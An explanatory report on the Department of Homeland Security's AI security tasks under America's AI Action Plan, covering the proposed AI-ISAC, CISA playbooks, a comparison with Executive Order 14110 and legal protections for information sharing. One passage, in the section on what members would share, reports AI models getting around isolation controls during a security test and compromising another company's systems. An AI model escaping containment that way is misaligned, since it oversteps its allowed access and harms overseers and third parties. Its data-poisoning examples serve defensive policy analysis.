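# The Department of Homeland Security's tasks under America's AI Action Plan

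## What the Action Plan asks DHS to do

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. It sets out what the Trump administration wants federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence, from permits for data centers to export controls on chips. President Trump ordered the plan in January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, which set a 180-day deadline, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. He revoked Joe Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, the same week. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting and oversees the implementation, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing.

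Seven of the plan's recommendations concern the security of AI systems and involve, or could involve, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS is the cabinet department in charge of border security, disaster relief and protecting critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, banking, hospitals and other systems whose failure would badly harm the country. One of its agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), handles most of its AI security work.

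Two bodies outside DHS share in the tasks. The National Cyber Director is the White House official who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests AI models and works with their developers. In May 2026, for example, NIST announced agreements under which CAISI evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By late November 2026 its official NIST page used a new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the plan uses CAISI. The center appears in four of the seven items, so its condition matters to DHS. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according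 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The best known of DHS's tasks is to lead a new information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI security, the AI-ISAC. An ISAC lets organizations, usually in one sector, exchange warnings about threats. A bank that detects a new kind of intrusion reports it to the finance ISAC, whose analysts study the report and send the other members a warning with advice. ISACs date from a May 1998 presidential directive that authorized each critical infrastructure sector to set up its own. They are private by design and usually managed by nonprofits, as the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* explains.

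### Legal standing

The plan lists every group of tasks under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", as shown in the full text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The stated objective, in the introduction Chiang reproduces on a personal website, is "to articulate policy recommendations". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler calls the plan "not self-executing", meaning that nothing in it happens until an agency acts.

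The plan gives these seven tasks no deadline, no funding and no penalty for inaction. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025) pointed to the lack of new spending. Cybersecurity Dive added that layoffs at CISA could make it harder for the agency to take on a project such as the AI-ISAC. In *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the R Street Institute, a think tank, expected the administration to work on the goals "in the coming weeks and months", though that timeline is not binding.

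Unlike the plan, executive orders are directions from the president to the agencies, and they often set deadlines. One that Trump signed alongside the plan gave the Commerce Department 90 days to establish a program for exporting American AI, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Only one of the DHS tasks has such a deadline, which comes from an earlier order.

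Sources differ on how many recommendations the plan contains. R Street counted more than 90, the American Action Forum counted 103, and a list by Curl has between 125 and 150, depending on how one counts collaborations. The plan has no checklist, so readers have to judge whether an item is complete from its wording, and the verb is usually the best guide. Items that use "establish", "issue" or "modify" should eventually lead to a product that an outsider can look for, while something as small as a phone call might satisfy those that use "encourage" or "collaborate".

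### Flaws in AI systems and flaws that AI finds

Several of the items turn on the words "AI vulnerabilities", which people use for two quite different things.

An AI-specific vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system itself, such as data poisoning, which the plan mentions. Suppose a water utility trains a model to recognize the early signs of pump failure, and an attacker slips false records into the training data. The model learns to treat one dangerous pattern as normal. Even if all its code is correct, the fault lies in what the model has learned, so a conventional software patch will not remove it. The utility has to find the bad records and retrain the model, or stop using it.

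An ordinary software flaw is different, even if an AI found it. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, announced a pilot in which state and local governments use OpenAI's technology to look for vulnerabilities (SC Media, *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot*, 2026). The model might find that a county's tax-payment page runs database commands typed into the name field. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades. They fix it by changing the code, and it would be the same mistake if a county employee had found it.

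Executive Order 14306, which Trump signed in June 2025, covers both. Its section on AI, as printed in the Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), is headed "Promoting Security with and in Artificial Intelligence". It opens with AI's potential for "rapidly identifying vulnerabilities", which is security *with* AI. A later paragraph deals with "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises", which is security *in* AI.

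What counts as progress depends on this distinction. An agency could pass on thousands of flaws that AI tools had found in browsers and routers without telling anyone how to deal with a poisoned model. Some cases are harder to classify. A bug in the program that delivers a model's answers to users is part of an AI product, but engineers fix it like any other bug. The order's phrase "AI software vulnerabilities" covers it, but the plan's "AI-specific vulnerabilities" probably does not. Criminals who use AI to write better phishing emails exploit neither kind of flaw, but they are a threat that involves AI, and some readers of the plan count them too.

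### The seven items and their tests

The Action Plan's seven items for DHS appear in two of its three parts. DHS leads two items alone, shares the lead on two more, and is one of several participants in another. The White House named no lead for the remaining two.

| Task | Who leads | Section of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the AI-ISAC | DHS, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity |
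| Issue guidance for private companies | DHS | Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity |
| Revise CISA's response playbooks | None named; the playbooks are CISA's | Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response |
| Encourage sharing of AI vulnerability information | Defense Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence | Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response |
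| Pass agencies' known AI vulnerabilities to companies | None named | Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity |
| Help AI developers protect their work | Defense Department, DHS, CAISI and intelligence agencies | Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations |
| Hold an AI hackathon | Defense and Energy Departments, CAISI, DHS, the National Science Foundation and academic partners, jointly | Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs |

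The AI-ISAC is the most significant task because it requires a new institution. It is meant to promote "the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors, and Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC without a sector of its own. The phrase "led by DHS" is unusual because the existing centers are private. It could mean that DHS would run the AI-ISAC, or only that DHS would lead the work of founding it and a nonprofit would then run it. It is also unclear who the members would be. The mention of sectors suggests hospitals, banks and power companies that use AI, but a later Cybersecurity Dive article described a center "for the AI industry", which suggests AI developers.

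A fair test leaves those choices to DHS but requires a working center with a named host, members who have joined, and reports that pass between them. Because the plan refers to sectors in the plural, the warnings should also reach operators in more than one. A draft memo or a launch announcement would not be enough, nor would meetings at which nobody exchanges reports. The reports must also concern AI security. Warnings about attackers who use AI might qualify, since "AI-security threat information" is a loose phrase, but a clearinghouse for ordinary software flaws would not, even if AI had found all of them.

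The wording on guidance is tighter. DHS is to "issue and maintain" guidance for private companies on "remediating and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats". A document can meet some parts of this requirement and not others. DHS or CISA has to publish the guidance, and private companies have to be among its intended readers. It has to cover both repair (such as what to do about a poisoned model) and response (what to do while someone is exploiting the weakness). Advice on building or buying secure AI is useful but falls outside this item, which covers what to do after something has gone wrong. "Maintain" also requires DHS to keep the guidance current as models change. A revised edition, or at least a stated schedule for revision, would be reasonable evidence of that.

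The word "threats" is somewhat ambiguous. Cybersecurity Dive took the item to include countering hackers' use of AI. It is more natural to read "AI-specific" as modifying both nouns, which would make the guidance about threats to AI systems. Guidance that covered only AI-assisted phishing would therefore be weak evidence that DHS had completed the item, but guidance that also covered threats to AI systems would satisfy either reading.

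Of the larger items, the revision of CISA's playbooks is the easiest to check, because a new edition can be compared with the 2021 one. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) gives federal civilian agencies one set of procedures for incidents and another for vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. It does not cover national security systems. The White House wants the playbooks "to incorporate considerations for AI systems" and to require each agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official, CAISI and others as appropriate. The task is complete when CISA has published an edition with both changes. A separate CISA guide to AI incidents would be a substitute at best, because the White House asked for changes to these playbooks.

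The content of any revision also matters, because the incident playbook in the 2021 edition is for confirmed malicious activity and excludes incidents that seem to result "from unintentional behavior only". The plan's reason for the whole section is that AI systems may fail and disrupt critical services, which can happen without an attacker. A new edition that added a paragraph on AI but kept this exclusion would meet the literal requirement without addressing much of that concern. The White House also wants agencies to update their own subordinate playbooks, but outsiders can hardly verify this unless the agencies publish them.

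Under the plan, the Defense Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence are to "encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information" as part of carrying out Executive Order 14306. The plan gives almost no detail on how, but the order is much more specific. It required the heads of the same three bodies to include AI software vulnerabilities and compromises in their agencies' existing processes for managing vulnerabilities by November 1, 2025. They were to do this by tracking, responding to and reporting incidents, and by sharing "indicators of compromise" for AI systems, which are traces, such as a suspicious file or network address, that reveal a break-in.

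The order provides the test for this item. To have met the deadline, DHS should be able to show that before November 2025 it was handling flaws in AI software through an existing vulnerability process and sharing some indicators from AI systems. Outsiders can't take legal action over a missed deadline, since the order states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Much of this work happens inside agencies, so if DHS says nothing publicly, that would not prove it had done nothing.

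The plan also calls for "collaborative and consolidated sharing of known AI vulnerabilities" from federal agencies to the private sector, through existing channels where possible. "Consolidated" implies that agencies share their findings through a common route rather than in separate notices, so one can check whether that route exists and whether agencies use it to report flaws in AI systems. The rest of the item is too loose to check. It names no lead agency, so no agency can be said to have failed, and the words "as appropriate" let agencies withhold whatever they like. "AI vulnerabilities" is also ambiguous. The surrounding text is about data poisoning and other attacks on AI, which favors the narrow meaning of flaws in AI systems, but an official could also count software flaws discovered by AI without contradicting the plan's wording.

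The item on protecting developers is too vague to test whether DHS has carried it out. The lead agencies are to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" so that companies can guard their innovations against hackers, insiders and other risks. The aim is serious, because a thief who copies a finished model takes the product of a very large investment. But the plan does not specify what the collaboration should produce, and the American Action Forum argued that the plan's steps to protect AI innovation would be unenforceable without action by Congress. One can at most collect evidence of effort, such as a named program in which DHS helps a developer defend itself against theft or sabotage. CAISI's own agreements to test models would not show that DHS had done its share.

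The last and smallest task is a hackathon, an event at which participants try to break or probe systems within a short time. The plan asks the agencies to recruit top talent from American universities to test AI systems for security holes, transparency, effectiveness, and how well their use can be controlled. The word "initiative" may imply a series, but most readers would consider the task done after one event that DHS helped organize and at which academics tested AI systems. A contest in which students use AI to find bugs in ordinary software would not count, because the plan calls for testing the AI systems themselves.

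## How these tasks differ from those under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023, and it stayed in force for less than 15 months. The order assigned tasks to most of the cabinet. DHS's five main security duties are all in section 4.

| Duty | Section | Deadline | Result |
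|---|---|---|---|
| Collect yearly assessments of AI risk in each infrastructure sector | 4.3(a)(i) | 90 days, then every year | 17 assessments in January 2024 |
| Work the NIST AI Risk Management Framework into guidelines for infrastructure operators | 4.3(a)(iii) | 180 days | Guidelines published April 29, 2024 |
| Set up an AI Safety and Security Board | 4.3(a)(v) | None | Board set up in April 2024 |
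| Try out AI for finding and fixing flaws in government systems | 4.3(b) | 180 days for the pilot, 270 for a report | Report delivered July 26, 2024 |
| Study AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.4(a)(i) | 180 days | Analysis released April 29, 2024 |

DHS also had to make it easier for foreign AI experts to immigrate (section 5.1), build a program against AI-related theft of intellectual property (section 5.2(d)), and work with allies on AI risks to infrastructure (section 11(d)).

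### What DHS delivered in 2024

Each infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency, such as the Treasury for banking. The order required these agencies to send DHS an assessment of how AI could make their sectors more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. CISA gave them a template with three kinds of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI failures caused by poor design or implementation.

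The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the agencies delivered all 17 assessments on time, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, but that none was complete. All 17 listed current or potential uses of AI in the sector, and 16 proposed safeguards. Only one estimated how likely the risks were, and none rated a risk by both its likelihood and its potential harm. DHS could see where operators used AI and often how bad a failure might be, but it had little basis for deciding which risks to address first. The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the pace of change in AI and gaps in DHS's instructions. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, though GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood.

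DHS drew on the assessments when it wrote its guidelines for operators. It also had to incorporate NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which dates from January 2023. The 180-day deadline fell on a Saturday, and DHS published the guidelines the following Monday, which MeriTalk counted as on time. According to Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*, the guidelines covered both protecting AI systems and defending against attackers who use AI. They also described AI's benefits, since the agencies had identified more than 150 useful applications in their sectors.

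The weapons analysis came out on the same day. Besides the analysis, Biden had asked DHS to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of AI models that might help someone build such weapons.

For the pilot, CISA compared AI and non-AI tools for finding flaws, both on federal networks and in a controlled environment. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* concluded that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a product that brought almost no improvement, and some tools behaved unpredictably. CISA tested only products available by the end of 2023, so these findings are a poor guide to current tools. The report went to the White House on the 270th day, completing CISA's one-time duties under the order.

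The AI Safety and Security Board started with 22 members, according to Biometric Update's *DHS forms new board to advise on AI deployments in critical infrastructure*. The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder* reported that they included the chief executives of Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. The secretary of homeland security chaired the board, which could only give advice. Because the subject was sensitive, DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires such bodies to meet in public.

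On November 14, 2024, DHS and the board published the Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure. According to Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), it sets out separate roles for cloud companies, AI developers, the operators who use their products, and others in keeping AI safe in infrastructure. Alston & Bird described the recommendations as voluntary. Executive Order 14110 had asked the board for recommendations on the use of AI in infrastructure, though it had not called for this document by name.

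### After the revocation

Trump revoked the order and many other Biden orders on January 20, 2025, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). The same day, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships on DHS advisory committees. Cybersecurity Dive reported that his memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

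The board remained, without members, until March 7, 2025, when DHS abolished it and seven other committees (*Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees*, 2025). One of them was the council through which the government and infrastructure operators had coordinated on security, and DHS did not set up a new system of councils, ANCHOR-CI, until July 2026. DHS said the eight committees had fulfilled their purpose, according to *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025). That explanation fits the AI board poorly, since its members had served less than half of their two-year terms.

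Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days after the revocation, required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Even so, CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* web page still featured both the guidelines and the framework in September 2025. Another CISA page, *Partner AI Publications*, still listed Executive Order 14110 itself, which suggests that the agency may not have updated its website. The two documents' presence there is therefore weak evidence that DHS still stood behind them.

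The order that required the sector assessments was revoked days before the second round was due at the end of January 2025, and it is unclear whether the agencies completed that round. DHS had told GAO that it would provide improved instructions by March 31, 2025. By February 2026, it had postponed this by two years, to March 31, 2027, according to GAO. DHS attributed the delay to a wider review of infrastructure policy, during which it had paused work on a 2024 Biden memorandum about protecting infrastructure.

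### The two sets of tasks compared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 stated what the secretary of homeland security "shall" do, whereas the Action Plan only makes recommendations. The difference matters inside the government, where officials answer to the president for carrying out an order. It matters less to everyone else, because the order gave nobody a right to sue over a missed duty and made the work subject to available funds, and President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

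The order's deadlines probably made more practical difference. The guidelines were due 180 days after October 30, 2023, so anyone could check whether they were late. DHS met the dates for its main products, although haste hurt the sector assessments. The AI Action Plan sets no deadline for DHS to establish the AI-ISAC.

The tasks are also narrower in subject. Under the earlier order, DHS had to consider harm that AI might cause as well as attacks on AI systems. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and a design error makes the software rank heart attacks too low. The health sector's assessment should have covered that risk, but a center for sharing "AI-security threat information" could reasonably leave it out because nobody attacked the system. The Action Plan does raise the possibility of AI failures in its passage on incident response, but otherwise its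 tasks for DHS are mainly about security.

The study of AI and weapons has moved from DHS to another department. In AGORA's copy of the plan, CAISI leads the evaluation of advanced models for weapons risks, in collaboration with agencies that have relevant expertise. DHS may well be one of them, but the plan does not name it there. None of the plan's seven DHS items repeats the earlier order's pilot of using AI to find flaws in government systems.

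The contrast is sharper on outside advice, because the plan has no equivalent of the board. Companies and academics would take part in several tasks as members of an ISAC or participants in a hackathon, but they would have no formal role in advising the secretary. Critics objected at once to the removal of DHS's advisers. In a letter on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), one senator warned that the move would interrupt national security work and delay legally required activities. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former DHS adviser predicted that new committees would tell the department what Trump wanted to hear. Both criticisms concerned the advisory committees in general. The AI board had weaknesses of its own, because several of its members ran companies that sell AI or the chips it needs, and its meetings were exempt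 from the usual rules on openness.

Neither president had DHS impose requirements on companies. The 2024 guidelines and framework were voluntary, as is everything the plan would have DHS do with the private sector. But section 4.3(a)(iv) of Biden's order gave White House officials 240 days after the guidelines appeared to coordinate steps toward making all or part of them mandatory. That period ended on December 25, 2024, less than four weeks before the order was revoked, and it is unclear whether any agency had acted. The order also directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government.

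Several ideas carried over. Voluntary sharing of information about AI threats had already begun before the Action Plan. CISA held an exercise on AI security incidents with private companies in June 2024 and published a playbook for such collaboration in January 2025. CISA's AI roadmap under Biden also included secure design, which means building in protection from the start so that customers do not have to add it later. The Action Plan says all AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" should be secure by design. The plan also keeps the NIST framework behind the 2024 guidelines, but tells NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

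### The dispute over the earlier approach

The administration made the change because it thought Biden's approach would lead to too much regulation. According to the Action Plan, Executive Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Trump's December 2025 order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

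"Foreshadowed" is a fair word for the DHS part of the order, which told the department to write guidelines that others might then make compulsory and to recommend ways of regulating AI models. The order did not last long enough to show how onerous the result would have been. "Paralyze" is much harder to defend as a description of what DHS did, because its published advice was not binding and at least some business lawyers liked it. Morrison Foerster (2025) called the November 2024 framework "targeted and practical guidance".

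The sector assessments are the best argument for the earlier approach. GAO argued that AI is changing too fast for the government to wait for problems before reacting, and that agencies need to know how likely and how harmful the risks are before they can choose safeguards. The objection to regulation does not really apply to the assessments, since federal agencies did the work and companies took on no duties. Trump could have dropped the path to mandatory rules and kept the assessments. A defender of the change could reply that the first round took up the time of nine agencies and still left DHS unable to rank the dangers, but the agencies had only 90 days and incomplete instructions, and DHS and the White House could have fixed both. An AI-ISAC would not replace the assessments by itself, because its members can only share warnings about weaknesses that somebody has already noticed.

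## Setting up the AI-ISAC

DHS had not launched the AI-ISAC by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan recommended it. It also had not publicly named a host or any members.

The fullest public account of the AI-ISAC's progress dates from February 3, 2026, when Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, spoke at a technology industry summit. He told reporters that the proposal was "a pre-decisional memo right now", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials had a draft but had not made a decision. The memo contained several options, and Andersen knew of no timeline. Cybersecurity Dive reported that several agencies were reviewing the draft.

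Later remarks were vaguer. At the Black Hat security conference in August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a flexible structure for sharing information between industry and government "needs to be built", according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, praised Gold Eagle, the White House's new clearinghouse for software flaws. The article doesn't mention the AI-ISAC, perhaps because officials have lost interest in it or because nobody asked about it.

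### Who would run it

Whether DHS or industry would run the center is still undecided. Andersen said in February that the administration was looking for the right balance between the two. He also hoped to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's efforts, according to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*.

DHS has some advantages as a host. It can draw on intelligence that private analysts never see, and CISA already deals with operators in many sectors. It could also open the center without first persuading companies to pay for it. The main argument for an industry host is that companies may trust it more. A company that has just found an intruder in its network may hesitate to tell the government, which also regulates it. A nonprofit would also be harder for a future secretary of homeland security to close, although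 it could still lose any federal grant.

DHS's most recent design for working with industry gives the government more control. Industries chose their own representatives under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS abolished in March 2025. CISA's director has the final say on who takes part in its replacement, ANCHOR-CI. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, argues that this could help CISA bring people together faster when a threat appears. But a former CISA official warned in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that federal oversight could weaken the independence that made the old councils good places for candid discussion. If DHS ran the AI-ISAC the same way, AI companies might set up a rival group, which Andersen said he wanted to prevent.

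### The case for using existing centers

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own center, thinks the government doesn't need a new body. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of an attacker's many tools, and that no separate ISAC exists for phishing or customized malware. Part of an ISAC's job is to assess all threats together and tell members which to deal with first. Sector centers can also tailor their advice to their members, and they already exchange warnings through the National Council of ISACs. IT-ISAC argues that nothing now prevents federal agencies from sharing any intelligence they have about AI threats.

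IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because a new center might compete with it for members and government attention. Its argument is still persuasive for attacks that merely use AI. A bank defends itself against a phishing email in much the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

IT-ISAC's statement hardly discusses AI-specific vulnerabilities. The argument is weaker for these because operators in very different industries may depend on the same model. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation says in a report, covered in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), that AI is "concentrated among a handful of foundation models" and that one attack could therefore spread across several sectors. An analyst at a single sector's ISAC might see only one odd report, but someone who also heard from hospitals and banks would have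 a better chance of spotting a common cause. The National Council of ISACs could make the same connection if each center recognized its own report as important and passed it on.

A small AI-ISAC could meet both concerns by mainly providing technical analysis for the existing centers. Those centers would collect reports from their members and forward the ones about AI systems. The AI-ISAC would then examine the model, contact its developer and send its findings to every sector. This would add the missing expertise without asking organizations such as hospitals to join another group, and DHS could still lead the AI-ISAC, as the plan recommends.

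### Who could join

According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies in the center would likely share information with each other and brief the government. Federal agencies could then alert other businesses and infrastructure operators. This would be the easiest version to set up because there are few leading developers and they know their own models best.

A center limited to developers would miss some of the evidence. If a utility trains a model on its own records, the original developer may never see those records or learn that someone has tampered with them. Operators like the utility would have to report such cases, but including them would give the center thousands of members instead of a dozen, making reports harder to keep confidential. The center could share full reports with only developers and a few analysts, and send everyone else a shorter warning.

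Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would settle part of the membership question in another way. The August 2026 report from Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends that the government add AI to the present 16 sectors, with CISA as the lead agency for its cybersecurity. The sector would include organizations that mainly develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems, along with data centers and AI chips. Organizations in the sector would get access to federal services, often free, such as help with incidents and tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that he expected frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but that any attempt to name a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war.

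The proposal could make the AI-ISAC easier to justify, because companies in a new sector would want their own center. But that center would serve companies that make AI. A hospital or water utility that only uses AI would remain in its own sector, so DHS would still have to connect the two groups.

### What members would share

Reporters who covered Andersen's remarks expected the center to cover a broad range of threats. Cybersecurity Dive listed sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. A broad center would interest more companies, but it would duplicate much of what other ISACs do. A center limited to weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them would have a clearer purpose and be easier to justify to IT-ISAC.

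Some incidents have no outside attacker. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during an internal security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A center for "AI-security threat information" should probably accept reports of such incidents, because the affected company's systems are compromised whether or not there was an outside attacker, and other companies would need the same technical details to protect themselves.

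The members would also have to agree on how much detail their warnings should include. A good warning about a poisoned model might include the model's version, samples of the false data and a description of the model's errors. The samples could reveal customers' information or a developer's trade secrets, and they could help another attacker copy the method before anyone has a fix. Leaving them out might make the warning safe to send but of little use.

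### Who would pay

The Action Plan provides no money for the AI-ISAC. If the government paid, small utilities could join for free, but the center would depend on each administration's budget decisions. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, shows the risk of relying on federal funding. After its federal support changed, those governments had to take on more responsibility for their own defenses, according to SC Media, although many have fewer than five full-time security employees.

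Dues would make the center more independent, but they would probably keep out some of the organizations that most need help. AI developers could easily afford to pay for everyone, but they might then have too much influence over how the center describes flaws in their products.

Congress could fund the AI-ISAC, but the main AI bill in the House, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give $300 million over three years to another agency, CAISI. Cybersecurity Dive's summary of the bill mentions no money for an AI-ISAC.

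### Legal protection for members

A company that reports an attack takes some legal risk. Its customers might sue, a regulator might open an inquiry, and discussing the attack with competitors can raise antitrust questions.

The 2015 information-sharing law reduces that risk. It allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" (technical information about attacks and weaknesses) and "defensive measures" with each other or the federal government, and it shields them from liability for specified kinds of sharing. An AI-ISAC could rely on these protections from its first day if the law is still in force.

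The cyber information-sharing law is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress has already let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). In February 2026 Congress extended it to the end of September, and a stopgap funding law approved on September 2 extended it to the current date. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Companies could still share information after a lapse, but their lawyers would have good reason to slow them down. Renewals of only a few months also make it hard to write a lasting membership agreement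 for a new center.

CIPAC used to offer another protection. DHS created it in 2006 and exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act so industry and government could meet in private. After DHS abolished it, some sectors became more guarded. According to FDD, the oil and gas industry, for example, stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS restored legal protections.

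ANCHOR-CI began on July 1, 2026, for an initial two years. Sources disagree about how much of CIPAC's legal protection it restores. FDD wrote that it preserves those protections, but Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and WaterISAC, the water sector's center, raised the same concern. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* described the missing protection as cover against "antitrust or regulatory exposure".

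Part of the disagreement is about what "protection" means. The Federal Register notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so private meetings are possible again. A former CISA employee writes in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that this exemption was the core of CIPAC's legal value, but that it never kept records out of reach of freedom-of-information requests. An exemption from open-meeting rules also does not stop a lawsuit or an antitrust case. That immunity normally takes an act of Congress, and Congress never wrote CIPAC into law. Industry may have had less legal protection than it believed, but that belief helped make executives willing to talk.

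The 2015 law lets companies share indicators and defensive measures with the government and with each other. A former DHS official quoted in CyberScoop's *Sources* described it too narrowly, saying that it covers only "one to one" conversations between a company and the government, whereas CIPAC covered larger groups. But the law might not cover a frank meeting at which executives discuss why their models are easy to fool. An AI-ISAC could send out technical warnings under the law, but it would need further assurance to hold such meetings.

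### CISA's capacity and the White House task force

CISA has lost more than a third of its staff during Trump's second term. In February, Andersen said the agency was working with DHS headquarters to fill the gaps. By September, it was looking for general infrastructure experts rather than advisers who know one sector (Geller, 2026). Generalists might suit a center that spans sectors, but the center would also need people who can examine a model and tell whether someone has tampered with it. CISA has to find those people while setting up the ANCHOR-CI councils, whose members it must approve.

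The White House has also assigned some of the same issues to another group. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026. This task force will coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups on AI security. Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is its chair, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, is a vice chair. At its first meeting, the group set up three subcommittees, on coordination with private infrastructure operators, on incident reporting and response, and on law enforcement.

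The task force met again on November 12. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that members discussed how to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The group did not adopt a rule or create any new legal protection.

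Public accounts of the White House AI task force's work have not mentioned CISA. Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA may be more involved behind the scenes. If it isn't, the White House is planning how companies should report AI attacks without the DHS agency best placed to receive the reports. The task force could still help the AI-ISAC by solving the legal problem, but it could also lead officials to feel that they no longer need an AI-ISAC.

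### An invented example: false data at a water utility

Suppose a water utility serving a town of 40,000 people buys an AI monitoring system that learns from its sensor readings and sounds an alarm when new readings look unusual. An intruder gets in through a contractor's remote connection and feeds the system false chlorine readings for six weeks, lowering them slightly each day. The system learns to treat low chlorine as normal. The intruder then stops, and some time later the real chlorine level falls. No alarm sounds, and a technician discovers the problem only when she tests a sample by hand.

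The utility can already report this to WaterISAC, which can warn other water utilities. WaterISAC's director told Starks (2026), in *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks*, that insecure connections through outside contractors are among the sector's biggest weaknesses, so its analysts would recognize at least that part of the attack. The utility can also call the FBI, and it should tell the company that sold it the system. That company could check its other customers, though it might prefer to keep quiet about a problem with its product.

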